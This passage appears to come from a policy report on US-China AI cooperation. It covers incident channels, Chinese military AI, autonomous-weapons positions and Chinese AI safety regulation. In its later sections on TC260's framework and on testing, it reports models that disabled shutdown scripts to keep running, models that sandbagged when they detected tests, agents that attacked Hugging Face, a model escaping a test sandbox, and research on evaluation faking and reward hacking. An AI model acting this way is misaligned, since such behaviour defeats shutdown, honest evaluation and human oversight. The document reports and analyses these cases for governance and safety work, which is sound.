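Someone at OpenAI or Hugging Face would first have to tell the US government, and an American official would then have to know whom to call in China. He Lifeng's trade officials could pass on a message, but other agencies deal with AI models and cyber vulnerabilities. Xiao recommends starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the plan also gave private companies no role, although they would usually be the first to know of an incident.

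A useful agreement on an incident channel would make each side acknowledge an alert within a fixed time and answer basic questions, such as whether the AI agents were still active and how to recognise them. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine test calls would help to create that habit and show whether each side answers.

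Even a channel with all four parts could not prove that an attack was accidental. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered the attack. A state could also attack deliberately and then report an accident. Technical help would be the best available evidence of good faith, because a government that hands over the agents' network addresses and explains how to shut them down gives up much of what an attacker would want to protect.

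Sun argues that the two countries can set up such a channel before they trust each other, as long as they admit that they share vulnerabilities. The Hugging Face case partly supports him. A Chinese model was useful in an American emergency because anyone could download it without negotiating access. But the help came from a product rather than from the Chinese government, so the case is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a call.

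Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would address the causes of accidents, while an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so duties that applied only at release would have come too late. China's 2023 chatbot rules also don't cover systems that are still in testing.

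### Is China the reluctant party?

The United States proposed the notification system on 20 September, and China agreed to an incident channel within a week. China was also working with the US armed forces on a separate memorandum to prevent military accidents. That work was slow, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) mentions differing views within the US administration. David Sacks's claim that China had "already rejected" a slowdown made China look like the obstacle to safety cooperation, but on talks and alerts, these events don't support that view. Still, the AI agreement left every difficult detail for later, so Beijing gave up very little by accepting it.

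Washington also made the dialogue harder for China to defend at home. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, a route that earlier controls had left open. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the chip controls while he was promoting the AI dialogue.

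Bessent sees no contradiction in this. He called American laboratories "our shield" and said the best protection against foreign AI was for them to keep their "substantial lead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). On this view, as in Amodei's plan, chip controls are themselves a safety measure. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead also gives him more freedom to approve talks.

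Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but Xi still met Trump, and the Chinese account of their meeting left out the chip dispute. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry said the restrictions on overseas computing were meant to suppress China's AI industry, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The ministry also protested against Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups for alleged theft of trade secrets.

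In September, Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The chip rule came 11 days before the planned AI session. If China did call off that session, the rule would be an obvious reason, and the decision would look more like an objection to American terms than a rejection of cooperation.

The leaders differed most on global rules. At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good", though he admitted that it had some bad elements and needed care. Xi urged coordination, and in July he had also asked for shared rules and technical standards. Trump was more openly reluctant than Xi, but his objection was to global regulation, and he had accepted a bilateral channel. It is also easier for Xi to support shared rules while nobody is proposing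 one that would stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model.

Neither China nor the United States joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Trump's absence was consistent with his speech at APEC ten days later. China's absence is harder to reconcile with Xi's appeals for international coordination, although Beijing prefers to work through the UN and most other governments did not sign either. Joining would have committed both countries to share alerts more widely than their September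 agreement did, and to accept some outside testing, which that agreement did not mention.

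## Military AI from 2017 to 2026: the national defence argument

The officials who agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026 handled finance and trade, and neither government's text on the dialogue mentioned weapons. But China's armed forces have been planning for AI since at least 2017, and the Chinese case against foreign limits is hardest to dismiss in defence. This is because an army that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war, which is far worse than the loss of customers a company might suffer by testing its models too cautiously.

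### Intelligentised warfare

In October 2017, three months after the State Council published its AI plan, Xi told the Party Congress to speed up the "intelligentisation" of the armed forces. Chinese strategists use the word for the third stage of modern war, after mechanised war, which was decided by engines and firepower, and informatised war, which was decided by networks connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. In intelligentised warfare (智能化战争), AI helps run the network by sorting sensor data, recommending or making decisions, and steering unmanned weapons. The main advantage is speed, because a side that finds a target, decides and fires sooner leaves its enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed.

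China's defence white paper of July 2019 described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". It acknowledged that the country risked technological surprise and a widening gap with the leading militaries. This applied the catch-up argument of 2017 to the armed forces. The 2022 Party Congress report called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, connects these orders to Xi's timetable for the armed forces to be basically modern by 2035 and "world-class" by mid-century. His essay appears in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

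Qi finds that AI is already widespread at the tactical level in both countries, where it speeds up intelligence work, unmanned systems, logistics and training. Both militaries are still exploring how to use it to command larger operations, for example to combine intelligence from several services and assign targets among them. He thinks both sides are wary of using it at the strategic level, which includes nuclear deterrence.

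The armed forces depend on civilian companies and universities for much of this technology. Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the policy of moving technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the military. Xi has chaired a Party commission on it since 2017, and in its AI plan that year the government asked civilian and military laboratories to share their results. The policy's aim has hardly changed, but Chinese officials use the phrase less often now that Washington cites it as a reason for sanctions. They prefer "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities".

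### What the armed forces have bought

Chinese military units publish many of their tenders and contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 66,000 of these records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. The buyers mostly wanted AI to analyse intelligence, predict when equipment would need repair, support information warfare, and help unmanned vehicles navigate and recognise targets. CSET estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems.

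Most of the 273 suppliers were private companies, and only 8% were on American export control or sanctions lists. A companion study in 2022 identified 97 AI chips in the purchase records, nearly all of American design. That October, Washington restricted chip sales to the whole country, claiming that controls on named companies had not kept American technology out of the Chinese military. These findings are fairly good evidence for that claim.

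CSET's second large study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations from January 2023 to December 2024. State-owned arms groups still won many of them, but most of the organisations with at least two contracts were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Reuters then found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek.

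These records are better evidence of what Chinese officers want than of what their forces can do, because units don't publish secret purchases and a contract for a drone that recognises targets doesn't prove that the drone works. The overlap between civilian and military suppliers still matters for any safety agreement, because an inspector who visited a Chinese AI laboratory might learn something about China's armed forces. An inspector might also learn about American forces by visiting the companies that supply the US military's classified networks.

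### The Iran war and the American memorandum

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an American system built by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

In a mid-April article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main journal, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed five uses of AI in the war: combining intelligence, assisting decisions, identifying targets, supporting operations, and shaping what people think (Chen, 2026, translated by Sinocism). He thought they had shown the world how much AI could change war and even civilisation. He also wrote that technological competition between the great powers had reached its most intense phase, which he called "close-quarters combat".

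AI takes up only a small part of Chen's survey of foreign threats, which also covers separatism, terrorism and espionage. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) concluded that the war was making Beijing feel more urgency about military AI, energy supplies and technological self-reliance. That is a reasonable inference about the leadership's mood, but Chen runs an intelligence service, not the armed forces, so his article is weak evidence of what weapons China will build.

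On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the American military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights three of the memorandum's provisions. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. Contracts had to ensure that no supplier could disable or degrade a system without the government's approval. The Pentagon had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and could add a classified annex.

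The second provision followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. The Fudan researchers concluded that American companies were becoming less able to set their own limits. They also expected faster American adoption to pressure other countries to catch up, and complained that the secret annex would keep outsiders from learning how the rules on human oversight had changed.

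The memorandum keeps some restraint by requiring military AI to be reliable and controllable and by making commanders responsible for how they use it. The Fudan researchers themselves cite Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who saw much continuity with Biden's policy on responsibility. Their complaint about secrecy is fair, but China has no known public counterpart to the American directive, so Americans know even less about Chinese rules.

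### Why limits would have to be mutual

Chinese officials seldom set out the defence argument in full, but its parts are easy to find. Rivals are already using AI in war, as Chen pointed out. A country that gives up a weapon while its rivals keep theirs exposes itself to attack or threats. It should therefore accept only limits that also bind its rivals, and should refuse even equal limits if they would preserve a rival's current lead.

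Chinese experts have long said that China's nuclear arsenal is too small for it to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia on equal terms. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) repeated this after the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November, and called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic for now. In the same article, the trade scholar Cui Fan applied similar reasoning to AI. He thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

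The claim that restraint exposes a country is true of only some limits. China's forces would be weaker if it alone gave up drones that can find targets while an enemy jams their radio links, but stronger if it alone refused to field drones that often mistook its own vehicles for the enemy's. The United States adopted Directive 3000.09 in 2012 without waiting for other countries. As Qi describes it, the directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These reviews protect the soldiers who rely on the weapons.

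The worry that a limit would freeze a lead also depends on what the limit covers. A cap on the computing power that armies may use for AI would favour America, which has far more of it. A cap on the number of small autonomous drones would favour whoever had already built the most, and China dominates world production of civilian drones. But a ban on a particular use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, doesn't depend on who has the better AI. China accepted a limit of this kind in the November 2024 nuclear statement, although GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that China had previously resisted a public declaration.

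### Each side's precaution is the other's threat

The main difficulty with the defence argument is that Washington can make it equally well. An American planner can cite Chinese procurement records or the 2022 Party Congress report and conclude that the United States must move faster. Chinese planners will then cite the American response as further evidence of the threat.

Qi describes this cycle from the Chinese side. Neither country wants to look weak in military AI, and each sees the other's new deployments as pressure and spends more to catch up, so they may "win the race but lose security". He thinks the problem is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which states that only want to be safe frighten each other by arming, because China and the United States also hope that AI will change the balance in their favour. This is frank for a Peking University scholar, since the defence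 ministry still describes China's policy as purely defensive. At a press conference on 26 November its spokesman, Chen Xi, said that China never engages in an arms race with any country, according to 中国军网's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

Nuclear weapons show how the cycle could become dangerous. China's smaller nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back. If American AI became good enough at analysing satellite images and sonar recordings to find China's mobile missile launchers and submarines, Chinese planners could respond by building more missiles, or by preparing to launch them on the first warning of an attack. Beijing would consider both steps precautions, but Washington would see a larger arsenal that could be launched sooner, and would have more reason to improve its search. Qi warns that in a crisis the weaker side could feel it had to use its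 weapons before they were destroyed. He recommends a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which Beijing has long favoured and Washington has long refused.

This does not make it safe for China to stop, because its deterrent would weaken if the United States kept improving its search. But the cycle makes the second half of the defence argument, that limits should be mutual, more important than the first. A government that took mutual limits seriously would keep proposing ones that both sides could check, while it continued to arm.

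Compliance is hard to check, however, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. Inspectors who read the code would also learn how to defeat the weapon.

### Chinese doubts about military AI

Some of the strongest warnings about fighting at machine speed have come from inside the Chinese military. Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college, expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, so that commanders would have to hand most decisions to machines. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security drew attention to this prediction in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Chinese officers have obvious reasons both to want such speed and to fear it, since the Party insists on absolute control over the armed forces and handing decisions to machines weakens that control.

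Other Chinese writers doubt that the systems will work. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing, and systems that officers could not understand or trust. Some also feared that AI would make it harder to stop a conflict from escalating. In July 2025 the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and called for research on the ethics and law of using them.

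Qi shares several of these concerns. AI leaves commanders less time to decide, and he thinks a fast automated battlefield could "seduce" them into escalating. An opaque algorithm or bad data could mislead them about what the enemy is doing. He adds that requiring a human to make the final decision on nuclear use is not enough, because AI can already have influenced the warnings and recommendations that leaders rely on. A president could order a launch because of a machine's false alarm.

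The Fudan researchers make a similar point about the American memorandum. Officers who trust a model's output too much and have no second system to compare it with may mistake a local clash for a strategic signal. In the same volume as Qi, Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS writes that a fake video of an attack can spread within hours, while experts may need days or weeks to expose it. Governments that distrust each other tend to assume the worst, so she wants them to consult for a few hours before responding to such material.

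The Iran war supports these doubts as much as it supports Chen Yixin's sense of urgency. An American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reports that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Whatever the cause, finding targets faster did not ensure they were the right ones. A Chinese planner could conclude from the war that China needs a system like Maven, or that it should avoid relying on one.

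Qi proposes a military channel for use when something strange happens. The two sides would establish only whether an AI fault was real, whether it was spreading, and whether someone had faked it, without trying to settle who was to blame. Each side would fill in a short template giving the time, the sector affected, how confident it was about the source, and what it had done to contain the problem. This would suit both militaries, because neither would have to explain how its systems worked.

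The Chinese and US militaries already hold meetings where they could discuss military AI. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese accounts of these meetings mention misjudgement, ships and aircraft, but not AI.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

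China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN disarmament conference in Geneva in December 2021. It asked all countries, especially the major powers, to be prudent, keep weapons under human control, and not use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It also asked for rules that all countries could help write, and for balance between development and *anquan*, which in a military paper mostly means security. It did not propose a ban or inspections. Xiao and colleagues include Qi's judgement that the paper's principles do not differ in spirit from American ones.

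Chinese diplomats were more specific in a July 2022 working paper for the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. They divided such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the Chinese paper | What would fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough of a charge, or other means, to kill | Software that only recommends targets |
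| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A weapon whose operator confirms each strike |
| No way to stop it | Nobody can end its mission once it has started | Anything with a working recall command |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target | A weapon that looks for tanks, even if it sometimes hits buses |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what humans expect | A weapon whose software stays the same after launch |

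The paper says unacceptable weapons "should include" these characteristics, which most naturally means all five together. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, because its own commanders could not call it off, it might attack them, and nobody could predict what it would do next. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth criterion alone describes something largely illegal. A ban based on this definition would require China and the United States to give up almost nothing.

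It would also leave out weapons that armies want. For example, a drone might fly into an area where the enemy is jamming radio signals, look for armoured vehicles and attack the first one it recognises, with no way to receive an order to return. The drone would be lethal, autonomous and impossible to stop, but it would meet only three of the five criteria because it selects its targets and its software does not change.

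The drone would not count as acceptable either, because the Chinese paper requires humans to be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Its status is unclear. The "acceptable" category is the more useful part of the Chinese proposal. If Beijing made it binding on its own forces, the rule would in one respect be stricter than the American directive, which calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement and does not always require a way to recall the weapon. As far as is publicly known, Beijing has not adopted such a rule.

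China had already taken another position that suited it in April 2018, when it said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on their development. The defence argument explains this well enough, since a country that fears its rivals are secretly developing a weapon wants to be able to produce one quickly. But a rival has the same fear, and a ban on use alone lets both countries build stockpiles that either could use on the first day of a war.

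### Summits, votes and the American record

Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. None of the texts produced at the summits is binding. The table compares how China and the United States responded to these and other international texts.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
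| US-led Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Voted for |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was short and general, and about 60 countries supported it. The Seoul text covered human involvement, testing and risk assessment in more detail, and about 60 countries again supported it, but China did not. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Until 2024, China looked more reluctant than the United States. It accepted the vaguest text and stayed away from the more detailed ones, which came mostly from the United States and its allies. It may have objected to their authorship or their content, and its record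 does not show which mattered more. Its abstention in the General Assembly is harder to explain by American terms, since Austria proposed that resolution, which mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect countries' views.

By 2026 the American record no longer looked much better than China's. The United States had written the Political Declaration and encouraged other countries to join, but under Trump it refused to endorse even the non-binding text in A Coruña. It had also long opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, preferring rules that each country applies to itself.

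Both countries faced another test in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, at a conference in Geneva. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had supported a call in a UN committee to negotiate one. The conference works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), whose headline also blames the United States. The members settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged its limits, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026), while the Red Cross regretted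 a missed opportunity.

Neither report describes China's part in the dispute. Beijing did not need to block anything because Russia already had, so we cannot infer from China's silence how it would have voted on a treaty with a broader definition than its own.

### The understanding of November 2026

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, experts were already calling for the two leaders to discuss the safe military use of AI, though Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that they might struggle to agree. The first news of an understanding came six months later, from the American side. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in an interview with CNBC. AsiaOne printed his words, which amount to three different versions:

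- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Bessent's first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor may be too slow. If such guns count as AI under the first version, both navies would have to change how they use them. Under the other two versions, the navies could keep using the guns as they do now. They could also use a drone that chose a single target by itself, unless the strike counted as a major action.

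The same day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would write them. He also repeated that whoever wins in AI wins, and added that America was ahead. This would not have reassured a Chinese official who already suspected that Washington wanted limits in order to stay ahead.

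Beijing has not confirmed Bessent's account in any of its known statements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but the call does not mention military decisions. His wording is broader than Bessent's because it also covers civilian AI, and stronger because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. But it is an appeal, not a report of an agreement. A week later, when a journalist mentioned the Shenzhen meeting, the defence ministry's spokesman replied that the two militaries would carry out the leaders' consensus, but he did not mention AI.

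Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration on the day of the meeting, in which they could have included the principle. In the full text, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeat that nobody can win a nuclear war. It contains nothing on AI, not even the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, perhaps because Russia had opposed such language.

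Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. "Major" has no definition, so a country that ordered a strike on a single radar station might consider it minor, while the country that lost the radar considered it major.

"Involved" is even less clear. It could mean that an officer examines the evidence for each target, approves a list the AI has drawn up, or only switches the system on. At the rate Newsweek gives for the Iran war, American forces struck a target about every 86 seconds. Someone may have approved each strike, so the whole campaign, including the strike on the school, could have satisfied Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come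 to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

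## What Chinese regulators, companies and researchers have done about safety

Outsiders have no agreed text for judging how China's armed forces use AI, but they have more evidence about civilian AI. Regulators publish rules and standards, companies release models with or without safety tests, and researchers write papers. Outsiders can compare all of this with what Chinese leaders say about safety.

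### Three versions of one framework

TC260, the CAC's standards committee, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and each new version has described loss of control in less hypothetical terms. In 2024 the committee said only that it could not rule out a future AI competing with humans for control. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the committee added a year later that a sudden leap in intelligence might happen before that.

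TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes things that models have already done. Some kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were in a test and performed below their real ability. One of the cases it describes matches the July attack on Hugging Face.

The table also draws on the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) and on *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

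| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility | Could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | Early signs already visible, including AI that improves itself |
| What TC260 wants from developers | Ethics reviews, regular safety tests and test reports | Safeguards that match graded levels of risk | Safety checks during training; tighter control of AI agents |

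The advice on agents fills a long appendix. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares the advice to personnel management: each agent gets its own identity and as few permissions as possible, a person approves risky actions, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when taking it out of service.

In his Shanghai speech in July 2026, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 repeated the list almost word for word in one of the five principles of version 3.0. A leader's warning can therefore reach technical documents quite quickly. But TC260 also kept the Party's order of priorities. It calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same passage in which it asks for research on common rules for catastrophic risks, and it still lists foreign export controls among the dangers of AI.

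Although many Chinese companies release open-weight models, the committee warns that users can remove the safeguards from these models and that a developer cannot fix every copy. It also complains that outsiders can hardly audit the safeguards in closed models, which are mostly American.

### Guidance and law

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that developers do not have to follow the framework, although regulators may use it as a benchmark. When version 2.0 came out, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC was using annual updates to the framework to keep its influence while holding back from new binding rules.

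Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that most of a company's binding duties depend on whether it offers a service to the public, as they have since the 2023 Interim Measures. Before launch, the law lets regulators require a security assessment and registration, and examine the training data, the labels people have added to it, and the algorithms. After launch, regulators supervise content, user protection and the labelling of AI-generated material.

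Neither Chinese nor American law gives an independent evaluator the right to stay in the laboratory during training, a right Amodei has proposed for American companies. Zhao adds that merely publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service, so China's rules may not cover the models for which Chinese companies are best known.

The 2025 national standards on generative AI, with the 31 risks that Colville examined, leave out frontier risks. The standards are officially only "recommended", but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* explains that companies must submit keyword lists and test questions when they register, which makes the standards compulsory in practice. An early preparatory document had mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed that reference and never restored it, even as frontier risks took up more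 space each year in the document that companies could ignore.

However, the drafters had finished those standards by the end of April 2025, too early for Xi's warning to the Politburo that month to have influenced them. Later rules are a fairer test of whether the warning had an effect, and the evidence from them is mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the article on AI that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 created no new legal requirements. The government has since adopted binding rules on AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that these rules ban virtual partners for minors but are less strict on companies than the draft was. They protect users, especially children, and have little to do with catastrophic risks.

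Regulators' work on agents is the closest they have come to binding rules on loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the world's first. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2025 that TC260's framework might preview future standards, and the agent standard seems to support that. It will turn one of China's main warnings into law if the final text lets inspectors check whether a person can stop an agent. If the drafters drop that part, as they dropped frontier risks in 2025, the framework's warnings will matter much less.

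Enforcement would also need testers. Officials said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that they wanted companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, admitted that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. His centre helped to draft version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

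### What companies disclose

Chinese companies have made several voluntary promises. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. That December, 17 Chinese companies made a vaguer pledge covering safety teams, red-teaming and more openness about models.

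Concordia AI's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, announced on 14 July 2026, found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations with at least one release. That is a low standard, because a company that did so once counts the same as one that does so every time. The figure also covers only what companies disclose, so a developer may test a model thoroughly but withhold the results, particularly if they show how to misuse it.

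No American count uses quite the same measure, but the best-known American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish safety results with most of their major models. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that 12 companies, including these three, had published or updated frontier safety frameworks during 2025, according to ZDNet Korea. But a framework explains what a company will do if a model becomes too dangerous, while an evaluation reports how dangerous the model is, and a company can have either without the other.

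Chinese companies' disclosure about safety may have improved since July. Concordia AI's newsletter has reported that ByteDance set up a safety department, that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, curbed the use of its models in cyberattacks, and that DeepSeek worked on "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, a precaution that matters more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. *AI Safety in China #25* notes that Z.ai and MiniMax have also described their safety work in stock-market documents. These are better evidence than a conference pledge because investors can hold a company to what it writes in them.

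The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia wrote the most detailed Chinese risk framework. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable dangers. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend work on it or withhold it. Chinese commentators attacked Anthropic for suggesting a similar conditional pause. In 2025 the laboratory tested models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and found that none crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) extends the tests to agents that expand their own memory and tools, and also tests ways to reduce the risks. The laboratory can apply its red lines to its own models but has no power to stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from crossing them.

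### Who else tests Chinese models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invites companies each year to register their models for safety tests. In February 2026 it added more frontier risks to the tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. It planned to run that year's tests in June and July and then publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

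The academy publishes results for only some of the risks it tests. Its earlier questions covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but its update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* found the same emphasis in the academy's later research report, in which all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Foreign governments cannot tell whether the other results are reassuring or alarming.

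A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it medium to low because it thought this was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It made the ranking before the attack on Hugging Face, which was both a loss of control and a cyberattack.

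Foreign evaluators have found similar problems in Chinese models. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. The British result means that China has to treat this as its own problem as well as an American one. It also supports exchanging testing methods, as Bessent and several Chinese scholars have proposed, since the British testers learned something Chinese regulators needed to know.

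Other outside tests examine political restrictions. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* gathers evidence that leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. The CAC regards such a refusal as a sign that a safeguard has worked, but a European evaluator may record it as a fault, so the two could run identical tests and disagree about which model was safer.

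### What researchers publish

Chinese research on these dangers is growing. In its May 2024 report, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 preprints and published papers a month on frontier safety. Its 2026 report found that the monthly number of frontier safety papers rose by roughly 60% from June 2025 to April 2026. These counts depend on which papers Concordia considers relevant, and they give a minor preprint the same weight as an important discovery. Chinese AI research as a whole has also been expanding, so the rise does not show that safety receives a larger share of researchers or computing power.

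In 2025 a team led by Yang Min of Fudan University studied "evaluation faking", in which a model behaves more safely because it recognises a test. The team placed models in situations that hinted at an evaluation and checked their written reasoning for signs that they had noticed. More capable models noticed more often. The finding is awkward for Chinese regulators, who rely heavily on tests before release. Researchers from Peking University and Hong Kong trained a model to check its own reasoning for deception, and reported 43.8% less deceptive behaviour on their test. Both problems also worry American laboratories, and anyone can read the results without an agreement between governments.

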